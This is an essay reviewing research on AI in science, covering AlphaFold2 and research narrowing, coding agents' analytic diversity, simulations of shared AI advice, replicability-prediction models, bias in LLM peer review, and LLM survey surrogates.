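The best evidence against narrowing comes from AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its genetic sequence. In July 2021 researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used the release as a natural experiment. It added little information about proteins whose structures scientists had already worked out in the laboratory, so those proteins could serve as a comparison group for the rest. They made up only 8% of the 570,000 proteins in the study.

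Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with one. The new papers on those proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which is some evidence that scientists weren't simply turning to them anyway. Hill and Stein found no similar rise in early drug research, though those data are noisy.

In *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) found a similar change among biologists who determine protein structures by experiment. The share of their work devoted to novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold2 the decline stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change came mainly from proteins for which AlphaFold's predictions had high confidence scores. Scientists still favored problems the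 tool handled well, as Messeri and Crockett would expect, but in this case those included proteins they had neglected.

Sun and colleagues offer an explanation of when this happens. For a project at distance *z* from existing knowledge, they define the information gain from AI as:

*r*(*z*) = chance of success with AI ÷ chance of success without it

If *r* falls as *z* grows, AI helps most with familiar problems and draws researchers towards them. If *r* rises, AI makes unfamiliar problems more attractive. AlphaFold seems to fit the second pattern, because what it learned from known proteins also applies to quite different ones. This difference could reconcile the protein studies with Hao and colleagues' results, if most of the tools in the 41 million papers they analysed helped mainly where data were already plentiful.

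But biologists can study more proteins without asking more kinds of question. Sun and colleagues also estimated that, among papers mentioning genes, the share that draw on structural information grew by 0.10 percentage points a year before AlphaFold2 and by 0.46 afterwards. Biologists were therefore studying a wider range of proteins while relying more on one kind of information about them. Hill and Stein's evidence makes a monoculture look less likely, because the new papers they counted covered protein function, gene expression and disease.

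### Many analyses of one question

Messeri and Crockett cite a study in which 73 research teams analysed the same data on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and reached different conclusions. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues gave the same task to two AI coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. The agents' estimates mostly fell in the same range as the humans'.

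Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the methodological diversity of the human teams and Claude Code exceeded it. This overstates Codex's diversity. On a scale where 1 means two analyses made identical choices, the median pair of Codex analyses scored 0.70, compared with about 0.45 for pairs from human teams and from Claude Code. Both agents also explored less than the human teams when choosing countries. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 10% of Claude Code runs and 5% of Codex runs did.

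Claude Code's results are still a good counterexample to the idea that one model must produce one method. They can't show whether Claude Code would generate a wide range of research questions, because the researchers supplied the question and most of the data.

Running many analyses also does not guarantee a sound conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select results that favoured the hypothesis, the number of Claude Code runs declaring support for it rose from 2 to 18 out of 20, while the estimates barely changed. A reader who saw dozens of analyses behind each conclusion could easily think it had been thoroughly tested.

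### When shared advice helps and when it harms

Narrowing isn't always bad, since a field should drop methods that don't work. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026), Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin used a simulation to find out when it does harm. In their model, 100 research teams look for the best strategy for solving a problem. A strategy consists of *N* yes-or-no decisions, and setting *N* at 20 gives about a million possible strategies. Each decision contributes to the strategy's score, and *K* is the number of other decisions that affect its contribution. If *K* is 0, a team can settle each decision separately. If *K* is 9, the highest value they tried, a change that helps one team may hurt another that has made different decisions.

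Suppose a team developing a drug must choose a computer model trained on data from either adults or children, and then run a trial in either adults or children. Using adults for both scores 0.7, using children for both scores 0.9, and any mixture scores 0.3. If a team that uses adults for both changes only one decision, its score falls, so it stays at 0.7, a local optimum, and never finds the better strategy.

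In each round, a team has a small chance of looking at its most successful neighbour and copying that team's whole strategy. Otherwise it either asks an AI for advice or tries changing one decision within its own expertise. It keeps a change only if its score improves. The AI can advise on 10 of the 20 decisions, the ones that represent the computational side of the research.

Fazelpour and colleagues first tried an AI that gives every team the same advice, to copy the computational decisions of whichever team is currently doing best. This improved the final scores when teams used the AI in moderation and at least 80% of the links between decisions fell within the computational half or within the other half. When that share was 70% or less, the advice made little difference at best, and heavy use lowered the final scores.

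Shared advice did harm in two ways. First, some of it didn't suit the team that asked. In the drug example, a team running a trial in adults might hear that the leading team uses the model trained on children. Switching would lower its score to 0.3, so it rejects the advice, but it has wasted a round it could have spent exploring. Second, when the advice did suit the teams, they all adopted the same decisions early and stopped looking before anyone found something better. Teams with expertise in 15 of the 20 decisions often made early gains that later turned into losses, while teams with expertise in only five kept a small benefit because they had less to lose by exploring less.

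Shared advice reduced the diversity of strategies by 25% on average, including in settings where the teams ended up with better scores. A loss of diversity like the one Hao and colleagues report therefore does not by itself show that science is worse off.

Personalised advice did better across a wider range of problems. This version of the AI looks at a team's whole strategy and recommends the one computational change that would improve it most. The advice therefore suits the team's other decisions, and teams converge more slowly because they get different advice. Varying the shared advice at random among the top tenth of teams didn't help when the two halves of the problem were closely linked, which suggests that variety alone isn't enough.

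The simulation is too favourable to personalised AI, though, because in it the AI has exact information about how much each change would help, and the teams recognise bad advice at once. Real scientists often want help with questions whose answers they can't judge.

### Whether scientists notice

The simulated teams cannot have the illusion of exploratory breadth because, as Fazelpour and colleagues point out, they receive their true scores and have no beliefs that could be wrong. The other studies don't test for the illusion either. They measured papers, proteins and the output of AI systems, not how much of their field scientists thought they had explored. Messeri and Crockett present the illusion as a risk they anticipate and offer no data on it.

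Evidence that research has narrowed doesn't show that scientists are under an illusion, because they may narrow their work knowingly. Those who see AI users publishing three times as many papers have a good reason to move to topics that suit AI, even if they know what they are neglecting. The psychologist with the online questionnaire knows that it doesn't measure behaviour. Pointing out the mistake could help scientists who overestimate how much they have covered, but if they are responding to incentives, funders and journals would have to change what they reward.

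The illusion seems most likely among people who enter a field after a tool has become standard. A psychology student who has only ever used questionnaires, for example, may not know that anything was lost when they replaced laboratory studies.

An experiment could test this. The experimenters would take a list of hypotheses about a topic and remove a whole category, such as everything that requires fieldwork. They would give the list to researchers in that field, telling half of them that an AI had compiled it and the other half that colleagues had. Each researcher would then estimate what share of the plausible hypotheses the list covered. If those who were told that an AI had compiled it gave higher estimates, that would be evidence that AI itself contributes to the illusion.

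## The illusion of objectivity: taking AI to have no standpoint, or every standpoint

What a field leaves out depends partly on who works in it. Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools can hide this from scientists in two ways. Scientists who ask an Oracle to summarise a literature, or an Arbiter to score a manuscript, may think the output reflects no standpoint. If they replace survey respondents with a Surrogate, they may think its answers represent every standpoint.

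Researchers would need different evidence to expose these two mistakes. One contestable choice behind an Arbiter's scores is enough to show that the Arbiter has a standpoint. Researchers have to compare a Surrogate's answers with those of real people from different groups to show that it doesn't represent everyone.

### The view from nowhere and the view from everywhere

In her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway argued that all knowledge is situated, because whoever acquires it has a particular body, history and training. She rejected the ideal of seeing everything from nowhere, as an Arbiter without a standpoint would, and also the idea that anyone could see equally from everywhere, as a Surrogate that represented everyone would.

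Haraway still thought objectivity was possible, as did the philosopher Sandra Harding, who distinguished weak objectivity from strong objectivity. Researchers with weak objectivity don't recognise that they have standpoints, so nobody examines the assumptions they all share. Strong objectivity requires them to state their standpoints and to work with people whose different standpoints make them more likely to notice those assumptions. Messeri and Crockett cite Emily Martin's 1991 study of how biologists described the sperm as active and the egg as passive in fertilisation. Martin argued that stereotypes about men and women had shaped the science and delayed a more accurate account. Repeating the experiments would not have exposed the problem if everyone who repeated them described the results in the same way.

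Diversity alone does not make a scientific community objective. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, summarises four conditions that the philosopher Helen Longino set for objectivity. The community needs public places for members to criticise each other's work, and members have to respond to the criticism. It also needs some shared standards for settling disputes and a diversity of perspectives. A diverse department whose members never read each other's work meets only the last condition.

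Messeri and Crockett say that science was long a monoculture of knowers, whose members were so alike that they mistook their shared standpoint for none. They fear that AI will bring this back, because a model reflects the standpoints of its makers and those in its training data. Crockett (2026) adds, in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, that OpenAI has not disclosed what its GPT models were trained on, and that companies adjust their models without telling users how. Scientists can't state a tool's standpoint if they don't know where it came from, so even those who want strong objectivity will find it harder to achieve.

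The evidence that diverse teams do better science is mostly about citations. *The preeminence of ethnic diversity in scientific collaboration* (AlShebli, Rahwan and Woon, 2018), which Messeri and Crockett cite, analysed over 9 million papers. It matched papers by ethnically diverse teams with otherwise similar papers and found that the diverse teams' papers had about 11% more impact. But matching can't rule out a common cause. A rich and famous laboratory can recruit from all over the world, and its papers would attract citations anyway. Citation counts also don't directly test Harding's argument, which is about reliability, because they measure attention.

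Messeri and Crockett's second piece of evidence is that scientists' choice of topics correlates with their race and gender. If people from different backgrounds tend to ask different questions, replacing many of them with one model would change which questions get studied, even if the average paper got no worse.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Messeri and Crockett had criticised an Arbiter before writing the 2024 paper. In 2020 Yang Yang, Wu Youyou and Brian Uzzi published models that predicted whether other researchers repeating a study would get the same result. Lee reports that they trained the models on 96 psychology studies and tested them on 317 others in psychology and economics, where 65 to 78% of the predictions were right. In 2023 the team trained a model on the text of 388 papers and used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers.

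Crockett, Messeri and three colleagues objected in a letter to the journal, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). Two of them, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, explained why in a blog post, *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. The training sample was tiny, and most of the 14,000 papers came from journals and subfields quite unlike those in the sample. Even small shifts of this kind can make machine learning models much less accurate. If funders started using the scores, researchers could also raise theirs by changing how they write.

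In a second letter, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) found evidence that writing style affects the model's scores. They first found that 37 of the 388 training entries were duplicates. When they rebuilt the model on cleaner data, it was right 70% of the time, slightly more often than the original, so the model had picked up a real pattern. But its scores also rose with the number of nouns in a paper. They tested 220 features of language and 75 correlated with the scores, though only five still did after they corrected for the number of tests. Subfields of psychology differ in style, so a model that gives higher scores to a particular style could favour some subfields over others.

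The modellers, Wu, Yang and Uzzi, answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). Kapoor and Narayanan report that the modellers defended the model by saying they had trained it on one subfield and tested it on another, but respond that all the training papers were ones someone had thought important enough to repeat, mostly from prestigious journals. Uzzi had also suggested a more modest use in 2020, quoted in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *An existential crisis for science*. Scientists could run their own drafts through the model and recheck their work if the score was poor. A wrong prediction would then waste some of their time but wouldn't lose them a grant.

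More data might solve technical problems such as small samples and unfamiliar journals, but it would not remove the choice Lee identifies, which is how to decide whether a study has replicated. The model learned from examples labelled with the replication team's own verdict. In practice, that team nearly always counted a study as replicated if the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Some epidemiologists think it is better to pool the old and new data and ask whether the combined evidence supports the claim.

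Suppose a study compares two groups of 100 people and finds a difference of 0.31 standard deviations (p ≈ 0.03). A replication with 25 people in each group finds the same difference, but p is about 0.27 because the sample is smaller. The replication has failed by the usual criterion. Yet pooling the data lowers p to about 0.01, so the claim looks stronger than it did after the first study.

The choice makes a large difference in real data too. In the project that supplied the first training set, the replication teams judged that 39% of studies had replicated, compared with 68% when the analysts pooled the data. Psychologists who want to know whether an experiment gives the same result twice may prefer the teams' verdict, while a health official deciding whether to act on a claim may prefer the pooled data. The model's standpoint here comes from which of these purposes its makers chose.

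Lee explains how people lose sight of such choices through what she calls *inference by false ascent*. They redescribe a narrow measure in broader terms, then use it for anything the broader terms cover. Librarians once used the journal impact factor to decide which journals to buy. People then came to call it a measure of "scientific impact" and started judging individual researchers by it. Similarly, a prediction about one kind of repeat experiment came to be called a prediction of "replicability", and its makers then offered it as a way to improve confidence in findings. An illusion of objectivity can arise this way even if the people who built the tool understood its limits.

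Later tests also raised doubts about accuracy. The US defence research agency DARPA funded SCORE, a large programme to assess the credibility of social and behavioural science. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that people using the best versions of two methods correctly predicted whether findings would replicate 76% and 78% of the time, while none of three automated systems was consistently effective. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) say they designed these systems to predict what human experts would think of a claim. Even a perfect version would therefore have reproduced the experts' standpoint.

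Newer AI systems do far better, according to the science journalist Jones (2026). But better systems can still carry over assumptions from their training data. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* describes a contest whose first two rounds used claims from SCORE and whose third used 41 claims about health behaviour. Teams had seen the earlier outcomes, which may have anchored their third-round predictions to a replication rate about ten percentage points too high.

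### Biased models and biased reviewers

AI does not yet provide unbiased peer review. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had language models review papers while changing details about the authors, such as their university, gender and seniority. The models consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. Seniority and publication record could change the decision on borderline papers, while gender had a smaller effect and only in some models.

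The bias was larger when the researchers measured it using the model's probabilities instead of its final scores. A language model assigns a probability to each possible score before it produces one, and averaging the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities, reveals biases too small to change the final score. An editor who checked only the final scores would therefore underestimate the bias.

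Human reviewers also favor well-known authors. In *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues sent reviewers a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior researcher's. This experiment and the one with an AI model used different papers and measures, so they don't show whether human or AI reviewers are more biased.

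The comparison may not matter much for prestige, since an editor can hide the authors' names from both human reviewers and the model. Prejudices about the content of papers are harder to remove, and here using a single model has a disadvantage that comparing average bias would not reveal. Suppose each reviewer, human or AI, has a 30% chance of undervaluing an unfamiliar method. If three reviewers judge independently, all three will undervalue it less than 3% of the time. If a journal uses the same model three times, all three reviews may undervalue it 30% of the time, and every other journal that uses the model may reject the paper for the same reason. Real reviewers share some prejudices, so the true gap is smaller. But this is still the best argument against a monoculture of knowers, and it holds even if the model is slightly fairer than the average person.

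### Simulated participants

Researchers usually create a Surrogate by giving a language model a description of a person. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes two versions. In one, researchers list characteristics such as age, gender and education, describe the experiment, and ask the model how such a person would respond. In the other, they give the model a real person's earlier survey answers or interviews, and it acts as that individual's "digital twin". Both could make research on human behaviour cheaper and larger in scale.

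In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When a model answered as a member of a group, its answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of that group more than what members said about themselves. The models' answers also varied less than real people's.

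The researchers trace this to how the models learn. Online text seldom states who wrote it, so much of what a model learns about blind people, for example, may come from sighted writers. Training also rewards likely answers, which makes unusual ones rarer. These models are now old, and a digital twin might do better because it starts from a person's own words. Still, this is direct evidence that a Surrogate can have a standpoint, which in this case was often an outsider's.

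Surrogates also do not always behave like people in general. Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* that language models failed to match human behaviour in a simple scenario and gave inconsistent answers.

Crockett and Messeri developed their own objection in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (2025). An illusion of generalizability is the belief that findings apply more widely than they do. Cognitive scientists already had this problem because they mostly study people in rich Western countries doing simplified tasks. Crockett and Messeri warn that AI surrogates could entrench the practices that made this research narrow, even though surrogates seem to broaden it by letting researchers simulate a Peruvian farmer as easily as an American student.

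The results are also hard to check, because researchers can only tell whether the simulated farmer is accurate by asking Peruvian farmers. A Surrogate would be most useful where researchers have no human data, but then they have to take it on trust. They have less need of one when they have plenty of data to validate it.

In the November 2026 talk that Ross describes, Crockett used a common experiment on generosity as an example of a narrow task. People sit at a computer, receive $10 and choose whether to share it with an anonymous stranger. Crockett called such research "DEAD", short for decontextualized, engineered, anonymized and disembodied.

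This criticism applies just as much to human participants. If people in fifty countries played the $10 game, the sample would be diverse but the measure of generosity would be as narrow as before. AI strengthens the incentive to use such tasks, because experiments that already consist of text on a screen are the easiest to simulate. Centaur, a language model trained on data from psychology experiments and presented in *Nature* in 2025, was meant to simulate human behaviour across 160 tasks. Neuroscience News reports a later study suggesting that the model fails to respond to the meaning of the language in its tasks, so it may match people's choices for different reasons.

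*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a reply to Crockett and Messeri, calls their critique "correct but incomplete". It distinguishes Surrogates, which replace participants, from tools that help researchers study more people. Cross-cultural studies are expensive, and conventional recruitment often fails in marginalised communities. The reply argues that language models can lower these barriers as long as researchers check the output against human data.

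The distinction is a good one, and it leaves little disagreement about Surrogates themselves. But tools don't automatically broaden research. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes an AI system that designed, ran and wrote up a psychology experiment with 288 human participants, using about 17 hours of computing time, excluding data collection. The participants were real people rather than simulations, but they took part online, in the kind of study Crockett considers too narrow. Whether such systems make research more diverse will depend on whether researchers use them to reach people in places like a village in the Andes or to keep repeating the $10 game.

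### Who believes that AI is neutral

Messeri and Crockett rely mainly on what scientists have written to show that scientists think AI has no standpoint, because evidence that a model has one doesn't show what scientists think. In one proposal, scientists wrote that language models could represent "a vast array of human experiences and perspectives", and in others they promised literature reviews with less "researcher bias". These phrases show that the idea appeals to some scientists, but people who propose a technology tend to describe it at its best. The claim about human experiences also applied only to properly trained models.

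Some builders of these tools are frank about the tools' limits. Messeri and Crockett quote an earlier paper, *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, that promised "systematic, fast, and accurate" predictions. The paper also says that its model predicts replicability without explaining it, and considers how researchers might game the scores.

Experiments on the public also support the argument. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?*, Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people were less likely to see bias in a decision that produced racial or gender disparities when an algorithm, rather than a person, had made it. Participants thought that an algorithm ignores who someone is and applies the same rules to everyone. This is very close to the belief that an Arbiter has no standpoint.

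But people don't always see algorithms as unbiased. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms* (2024), Celiktutan, Cadario and Morewedge showed participants decisions from algorithms trained on the participants' own choices. Participants saw more bias in the algorithms' decisions than in their own, even when the decisions were identical, and about as much bias in the algorithms as in other people. Apparently, people who know that a model learned from human judgements can recognise that it may have inherited human prejudices.

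Neither study tested scientists evaluating research. Scientists may be better informed about algorithmic bias than the public, since researchers have been publishing evidence of it for years. But they also have more reason to want a neutral judge, especially after an unfair review.

Many scientists may believe only that AI is less biased than the people it would replace, which is a weaker belief than the one Messeri and Crockett describe. This could be true of some biases and false of others, and where it's true, it isn't an illusion. But an editor who believes it could still make the mistake that worries Messeri and Crockett, by comparing the model with one human reviewer at a time and forgetting that it would replace thousands of them.
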